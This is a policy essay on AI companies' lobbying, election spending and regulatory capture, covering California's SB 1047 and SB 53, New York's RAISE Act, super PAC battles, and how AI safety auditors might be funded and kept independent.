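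The contrast between industry and civil society is probably sharper than the classification suggests, because the researchers put trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase, in the civil society group. The responses are also poor evidence of influence, because the administration already wanted the light regulation that companies asked for. In January, before anyone had responded, the president had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

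### Advisers, new hires and paid research

Officials need technical advice, and the people best able to give it often work for AI companies or have invested in them. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed Altman, Amodei and Huang to a board that advised it on AI safety. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that some companies have also hired people with close ties to the Trump administration, and that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom.

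Money for research can affect policy without any instruction from the donor. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with a team of researchers soon after the team's leader praised a European fine against Google. Google and the family foundation of its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million. New America denied that Google played any part in the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. Even so, other researchers who depended on the same donors could conclude that criticizing Google was risky.

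Foundations can also fund organizations that shape AI policy. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND, a large research institute, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of very large models, including Anthropic and its competitors, to report their safety tests to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. RAND's chief executive was then one of Anthropic's trustees. These connections gave people close to Anthropic a way to make their views heard, but they don't show that Anthropic directed RAND's work on the order.

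### California's two attempts

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a careless developer before any harm happened.

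That July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. The company wanted most enforcement to wait until a catastrophe had occurred or was imminent, and it opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models. In August the legislature made both changes, but it did not adopt all of Anthropic's requests. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is unusually clear evidence of one company's influence on a bill's wording, because the requests and the amendments are both public.

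OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should make such rules. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, some of whom worked for companies that opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying it applied only to the most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The companies' opposition may have persuaded him, but several Democratic members of Congress had also urged a veto.

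Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose company had received money from Andreessen Horowitz. Still, the group recommended that the state require developers to be more open and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill along these lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

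SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves out the audits and most of the legal liability that companies had fought over in SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply with federal or European arrangements instead of separate state requirements. The industry seems to have delayed regulation by a year and weakened it, but could not prevent it. California's lobbying filings don't break down a company's spending by bill, so the amount spent on SB 1047 and SB 53 is unknown.

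### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked in the technology industry, was one of its two main sponsors. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In New York, the governor can bargain over changes before signing a bill. After companies lobbied against this one, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of it with wording from California's law. The version she and the legislature agreed on in December dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept some provisions that California's law lacks, including an oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents (California usually allows 15 days).

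The companies had more bargaining power in New York because California had already passed SB 53. They could ask Hochul to match that law, which sounds more reasonable than asking for no law at all. Hochul may also have wanted consistency for her own reasons, so lobbying may not fully explain the lower fines.

### The order that Trump dropped

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which AI companies could let national security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the order, and officials had spent weeks negotiating the text. Trump postponed the signing ceremony indefinitely when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way.

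Sacks had called Trump that day, and Musk and Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended official briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He later told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice, and that a future president could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

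The timing makes this the strongest of the American cases for the influence of personal access, although the account of the calls comes largely from unnamed sources. Trump may also have had other reasons. Kahn describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who would run the tests, and public disagreement among Trump's advisers about licensing. A later order asked companies for a voluntary 30-day review.

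Anyone judging by lobbying totals would have predicted the wrong result. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on registered lobbying that quarter and still lost because of a few telephone calls, which executives generally don't have to disclose. Two of the leading developers supported the order, so the industry as a whole did not stop it. Because Musk helped stop a voluntary test, his agreement with Amodei four months later looks less like a commitment.

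Presidents can also put pressure on companies. In the same article, Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

### Mistral and the European AI Act

Mistral, a small French AI developer, gained influence in Europe by persuading governments that its interests were also theirs. In June 2023, a few months after Mistral was founded, the European Parliament voted to add duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Mistral argued that such duties would hold back European companies while they tried to catch up with American ones. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of the company's advisers and shareholders.

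France, Germany and Italy took up the argument in November, when the law was almost finished, and proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead. Their proposal failed, and the agreement reached in December made documentation compulsory for general-purpose models and set stricter safety duties for the largest ones. But it exempted openly released models, which Mistral specialised in, from some of the documentation requirements unless they were powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

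Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the campaign for a European champion had served an American company all along. A developer can want independence and still need computing power, so the partnership doesn't prove them right. But it shows why officials should ask who would benefit before treating one company's interest as their country's.

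### Leading the Future against Public First

Some AI executives and investors also try to influence who gets elected to make laws. They do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. A month earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the industry needed a friendlier Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same amount.

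Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) put Anthropic's gift at $20 million in March. Sledge adds that Anthropic's money went to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not be used on elections. This condition has limited effect, because a restricted gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

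The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district after writing the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came a close second. Leading the Future had punished him for writing a law it disliked, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the spending raised Bores's profile and made the race national news.

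### Why the totals differ

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $50.7m | Both networks' spending on the primaries (Sledge) |
| $79m | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle (Stan) |
| At least $117m | Public First's own figure of $63m plus at least $54m for Leading the Future (NDTV Profit) |

The first total stops before the general election. The second covers only congressional races but includes committees outside the two networks, such as Guardrails Alliance, which spent more than $1 million against two candidates it considered too close to the industry. The highest total relies partly on Public First's own accounts and includes at least some state races, such as Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent $2 million. It may also include spending on staff and general advertising.

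Spending totals for the Bores primary vary for similar reasons. Sledge found $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records. The Arizona Capitol Times reports nearly $19 million from three committees supporting Bores, in addition to the $8 million spent against him.

Pledges also cause confusion. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, but by June it had raised a little over $75 million, according to WYSU (2026). It spent $54 million and finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Together, these amounts are close to what it had raised by June, so much of the promised money probably never came. One reason, NDTV Profit reports, is that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected.

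### What a win rate leaves out

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published the count. These win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

A better measure than the win rate is the number of candidates who won minus the number who would have won without the money. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without its help and 8 who have an even chance. About 43 would win without the network, so 41 victories would suggest that its money achieved nothing. A network that backed 17 candidates with even chances could expect 8 or 9 victories. Ten would be slightly better, but the difference could easily be luck. Nobody knows the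 true chances, but a win rate that ignores them mostly reflects how cautiously a network chose its candidates.

In a safe seat, money can still matter in the primary, which often decides who will hold the seat. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for almost half of the advertising for one successful primary candidate, Chris Gober (The Texas Tribune, 2026). But Leading the Future also spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

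The network spent the most in a competitive race on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost despite $4.8 million from two committees linked to the network. Most other Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but voters turned against the president's party that year, so these defeats are weak evidence of how AI money affects elections.

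Donors may hope that a legislator will be grateful even if their money didn't change the election result. The early signs are mixed. Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help, then publicly supported state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter Congress with Public First's support.

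Opponents of regulation also need fewer allies than its supporters do. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Democrats will have 56 seats and would need at least four Republican votes to pass an AI law that other Republicans opposed. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election. The network could lose most of the close races and still block laws it opposes.

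### Companies' money and their leaders' money

| Payment | Who gave it | Company funds? |
|---|---|---|
| $20m to a nonprofit linked to Public First | Anthropic | Yes, but not for elections |
| $1m to Public First | Dario Amodei | No |
| $25m to Leading the Future | Greg Brockman | No |
| $25m to Trump's political committee | Greg Brockman and his wife | No |
| $445m on the midterms | Elon Musk | No |

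OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors funded the super PAC Leading the Future. The company itself did not, though news reports often describe the group as OpenAI's super PAC. In May, OpenAI favoured voluntary testing while Brockman was funding a campaign against the legislator who wrote a state safety law. His donations show what one of OpenAI's most powerful managers wanted. If they also count as the company's conduct, OpenAI was working both for and against oversight.

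Brockman canceled the payment because OpenAI's employees objected. It was legally a personal matter, but they evidently saw a connection between it and the company. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The cancellation fits the view of a firm as a coalition whose members restrain one another, even outside its official decisions.

Anthropic's gift is better evidence of what the company wants, because the company itself made it and set the conditions. But it doesn't show whether the company's aims differ from its founders', since Amodei gave to the same side. Musk's $445 million, reported in The Straits Times' *US midterms*, is the weakest evidence of what any AI company wants, because he spent $205 million of it on one Senate race in Texas and his political interests extend far beyond AI.

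In September 2025, Meta announced a super PAC to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry and promised it tens of millions of dollars of company money. This is corporate political spending, but it may reflect Mark Zuckerberg's own aims, because he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

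## Whether the rules companies ask for protect them from competition

Leading the Future's donors want light regulation, which would save their companies money. It is harder to explain why a company would ask for strict rules on its own industry. Its leaders may believe the technology is dangerous. They may also expect the rules to hurt competitors more than they hurt the company.

### How an industry can gain from regulation

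The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, a line that Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*. He reasoned that each company has more at stake in a rule than each customer does, and so has more reason to act. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and brings five companies $100 million each. The customers together lose as much as the companies gain, but no customer will spend a day fighting over $5, while each company can profitably spend millions. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new company onto the main long-distance routes since its creation in 1938.

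Companies can capture regulators without bribing anyone. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), capture often works through companies' greater expertise, officials' moves between government and industry, and influence over the agenda.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules can attract sincere support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their competitors for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public and accept help from the bootleggers in private. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies this story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists, and accepts that many of them are sincere.

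A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs." A lawsuit that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965 alleged that large coal companies had agreed with the miners' union to force high wages on every mine. The large companies used machines and needed fewer workers per ton, so high wages would have hurt small mines more.

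Testing requirements can also protect large companies from competition, even when nobody planned it. After Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, some because of lead paint, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Small toymakers struggled with the cost, while the regulator allowed Mattel to use its own laboratories. Congress eased the burden on small toymakers in 2011.

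### What a $20 million audit does to competition

Suppose the law requires every AI developer to pay for a yearly safety audit that costs $20 million, whatever the developer's size.

| Yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $100 million, no exemption | 20% |
| $100 million, exempt below $500 million | 0% |

Without an exemption, the largest company could gain more from the audit requirement than it pays. If the audit drives the smallest company out of business, half of that company's customers might move to the largest, bringing it $50 million in sales. If the largest company keeps half of that as profit, it gains $25 million from an audit that cost it $20 million. Exempting companies below $500 million removes this advantage, because the smallest company no longer pays for an audit.

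The exemption creates a different problem at the threshold. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue owes the entire increase to the auditor, so it might stay small or sell itself to a larger company. A levy of 0.04% of revenue would avoid this jump, because a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $200,000 and one with $50 billion would pay $20 million. The largest companies would then pay for most of the smaller ones' audits.

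Anthropic's own proposal has a similar exemption. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), had suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. A company trying to burden small competitors would probably not have raised the cutoff fivefold, though Anthropic's revenue had grown so much in the meantime that both figures were small in comparison.

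Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold. WIRED's reporter replied that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars to build, so a handful of promising startups arguably could meet it. A startup with no sales and a $1 billion research budget would spend 2% of that budget on the audit in the example. The expense would be a nuisance, but it would not keep a company with that much funding out of the market.

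Thresholds help preserve competition, but they also make the rules less protective. Ball (2025), a policy analyst, estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A company small enough to be exempt could therefore soon build a model as dangerous as those the rules were written for. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. Such a threshold would cover dangerous models from small developers, but it would also bring back the 20% cost.

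### A demanding test of capture

Critics often call a policy captured because a company likes it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture has to:

a. say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can challenge;

b. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;

c. show that the industry meant to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

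The first step, defining the public interest, causes the most trouble with AI. Compulsory testing serves the public interest if the goal is the lowest possible risk of catastrophe, but may work against it if the goal is cheap AI from many competing suppliers. Much of the argument over Anthropic's motives is a disagreement about which goal defines the public interest.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry has skewed a rule in its favor but the rule still does more good than harm. Mattel's use of its own laboratories might be weak capture, since children's toys still had to pass tests.

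Stigler was mainly concerned with capture that adds rules to keep competitors out. But an industry can also capture policy to weaken or prevent rules. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, accepted gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. These companies wanted less supervision rather than protection from new drillers.

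The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed about AI mostly feared capture that leaves rules weak or absent. State legislation gives this fear some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. New York's RAISE Act comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the governor weakened it after companies lobbied against it, though she may have had her own reasons.

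A law that copies industry practice can require nothing new of the leading companies, which disappoints people who wanted more safety, while also making newcomers adopt procedures that the leaders have already paid for.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading advocate of open models, said people were using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". When Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, Axios expected new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

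The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that the usual conditions for capture are present in AI safety regulation. Dickinson reaches a similar conclusion about technology law as a whole. He prefers old, general rules that no company has shaped to suit itself, such as the right to sue for harm. Such rules work well for ordinary injuries but badly for catastrophes, because a bankrupt developer cannot compensate its victims.

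Anthropic's defenders have three replies. One is that the thresholds spare small firms, which is largely true of the $20 million audit. But the charge about open models doesn't depend on a firm's size. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the framework, Amodei says governments should be able to block a dangerous model's release or reverse it. Anthropic can switch off a closed model, but a company that lets people download its model can't get the copies back, and users can remove the safeguards. A strict version of the rule could therefore stop open frontier models altogether, however rich their developers were.

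That would be worth a lot to Anthropic, since freely downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones and help keep prices down. The commercial motive is also hardest to separate from the safety argument here, because a dangerous model is a greater threat if nobody can recall it. Anthropic's treatment of open models that pass the tests would help tell the two apart. If it supported their release, it would be accepting competition that a company seeking protection would try to prevent.

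Another reply is that most of the industry's political spending has gone towards opposing rules. In the 2026 elections, the largest donors to the side that favours light regulation gave far more than Anthropic and Amodei gave to the other side. This shows that the industry as a whole is not seeking rules to gain a monopoly, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic is, since competitors would pay to stop a rule that raised their costs.

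A proposal may be right even if it is self-interested. DuPont expected to profit from the treaty that limited CFCs, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. A legislator deciding whether to require tests needs to know whether they would work and what they would cost. A company's motive doesn't answer either question, but it is a reason to check the company's evidence more carefully, especially evidence that nobody else can see.

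### When safety work holds off regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a different way in which talk of safety can serve companies. They divide technologies that reduce the burden of law into two kinds, following a 2003 analysis of file-sharing networks by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Mechanisms of avoidance put conduct outside an existing law, as when a company trains a model on artificial data and argues that privacy law doesn't apply. Mechanisms of change influence laws that governments have yet to write. Yew and Judge place three safety practices in the second group:

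- Evaluations. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but also say that the science is too new for detailed laws. Governments then pay for more research into testing, which makes the voluntary promises look more scientific.

- Alignment techniques. When AI systems supervise other AI systems, attention moves away from the people who did the work and could answer for mistakes.

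- Open-source releases. Companies call open models a source of innovation and ask for exemptions. Google did so in 2021 while the EU was drafting its AI Act, and the final act exempted many open-source systems. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions to California's SB 1047.

Yew and Judge argue that a technique can make AI safer and still serve to keep regulators away. Their last example also weakens the accusation that Anthropic uses the law against open models, since the makers of open models have sought favourable legal treatment too.

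Amodei wrote in 2024 that the young state of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In June 2026 he wrote that the risks were now clear and it was time for binding rules. The science of testing is still young, so Anthropic would have had no reason to drop the earlier argument if it had only been a way to put off regulation. The change counts against Yew and Judge's account, at least for Anthropic.

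The account fits OpenAI somewhat better. In 2023 it called evaluations nascent and asked the government to help develop them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, has since accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Bores was not a neutral witness, because he had just lost an election in which OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against him.

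Birhane and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), go further than Yew and Judge and say the public should treat capture by AI companies and governments together as an emergency. That fits the United States, where the president has opposed binding rules on his own account. It also makes the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test harder to meet, because lobbying may not have changed anything if the government already wanted what the industry wants.

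### Testing the proposals

Anthropic wants mandatory tests for frontier models, which Amodei compares with airliners that need approval before they carry passengers. Under his plan, a qualified outside body would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

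No government has adopted the plan, so there is no policy change to apply the test to. The plan could be an attempt at capture, and its treatment of open models fits that reading, but most of its details are evidence against it. Fines that rise with revenue fall hardest on large companies, and a law limited to four dangers would be hard to use against an ordinary competitor.

**Waiting periods.** Amodei wants frontier companies to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. This would set back the leading company most. Developers that have not reached the frontier could keep working and catch up, so the rule is a poor barrier to entry. It would still help the leaders by letting them all spend less on racing one another. Customers would wait longer for better models, and whether that harms the public depends on how dangerous the models are.

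OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework describes federal preemption of state laws much more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those details, companies would be free of the old rules before the new ones existed. If OpenAI's lobbying caused that gap, it would be regulatory capture by weakening the rules. A law in which state rules lapse only once federal inspectors are at work would avoid the gap and still give companies the single standard they say they need.

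**California's SB 813**, introduced in 2025, takes up an idea similar to Ball's. In his scheme, the government authorises several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining is voluntary, and certified developers are protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas competing private bodies can try different methods. They could also pass safety information between companies that antitrust law discourages from talking directly.

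An early version of SB 813 was the proposal with the clearest benefit for the industry, because it gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The public would lose some of its right to sue and get better safety in return only if certification was strict, while companies would have a strong incentive to seek the most lenient certifier. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against this. He made the proposal before he joined OpenAI, where he is now head of strategic futures, according to Axios.

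**California's AB 1405**, a companion proposal also from 2025, would regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct, and they could not go straight from auditing a company to working for it. Stigler would have worried that auditors might use enrolment to keep newcomers out, since he thought professions often use licensing that way. But enrolment is a mild requirement, and the AI developers themselves gain little from it.

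**Illinois's SB 315.** Amodei lists SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Anthropic's support alone doesn't meet the test, because requiring companies to disclose more about safety moves policy toward the public interest by most definitions. A critic would have to show that Anthropic's help prevented a stricter bill. Fernandez now says that transparency and self-reporting "are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems, which is an odd thing for the company to say if it wanted those laws instead of tougher ones.

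**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press and others reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is not enforceable in court. It is a small gain for the public over having no rules, but it is also exactly what an industry would want in place of a binding law. Calling it regulatory capture would require evidence that a binding law was otherwise likely, and Trump had shown little interest in one. The accord would look worse if companies later cited it as a reason for Congress to do nothing.

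Companies can also capture regulation by influencing whom it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both can make the product safer and better, since each can rely on the other to do its part. Developers who want the law to regulate only uses of AI are therefore asking for a rule that suits them and may backfire. By this measure, Anthropic's request for rules on developers is less self-serving.

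### Who pays the auditor

Nearly all these proposals rely on auditors, so how well they work depends largely on whom the auditors want to please. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose their business.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, tested a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly chose some factories for a new system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a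 factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The same arrangement could work for AI, with developers paying a levy into the fund. It would be harder to run. A second team can measure smoke again within days, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Far fewer people are also able to do the work, so random assignment might give a model to someone who doesn't understand it.

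*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents, and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei's plan includes such a market as an alternative to a government agency. Unlike in Ball's scheme, no company could opt out. But companies would still choose and pay their regulator, as banks did with the rating agencies, so the licence would have to be valuable enough that no regulator would risk losing it for one customer.

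*Both eyes open* (2023), a study based on game theory, warns governments against paying these regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well when inspection is thorough, so the regulators would earn little and stop investing in better tests. The study recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money if they miss something they should have found. Someone else would have to discover what they missed, so the government would still need its own experts.

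### Money, evidence and jobs

Wei and colleagues recommend independent sources of funding for those who study and regulate AI. A levy on AI companies helps only if they can't bargain over it. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI regulator that promised a decision within 30 days in exchange for its budget could expect similar pressure to rush. Funding from taxes avoids this bargain, but a legislature friendly to the industry can cut it.

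Public evidence makes it harder for a company to be the only source of facts about its own models. Much of the testing is currently private. Yew and Judge cite a report that the British government's AI testing institute often does not publish its findings or whether companies acted on them. Companies also help design the tests. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that firms such as Scale AI worked with the American and British institutes on their safety standards. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. A regulator could still publish whether the model passed, what kinds of tests were used and who paid for them, and let outside experts with security clearance check the rest.

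Openness doesn't give everyone equal influence, however. Businesses cite relatively few sources in their comments on AI rules, but they may still sway regulators. In a 2006 study that Tran and colleagues cite, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that federal agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted. Requiring written answers to the best contrary evidence would give courts and journalists something to check.

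Rules on changing jobs are meant to stop officials from going easy on a company that might hire them. The danger is real for AI, because companies pay far more than governments do. But officials who want such a job also have a reason to show how good they are. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been tougher in enforcement. A long ban would also discourage experts from joining the government, and a regulator without experts would have to rely on what companies told it. Barring officials for about a year from joining a company whose models they personally tested would cover the most obvious conflicts and discourage fewer experts.
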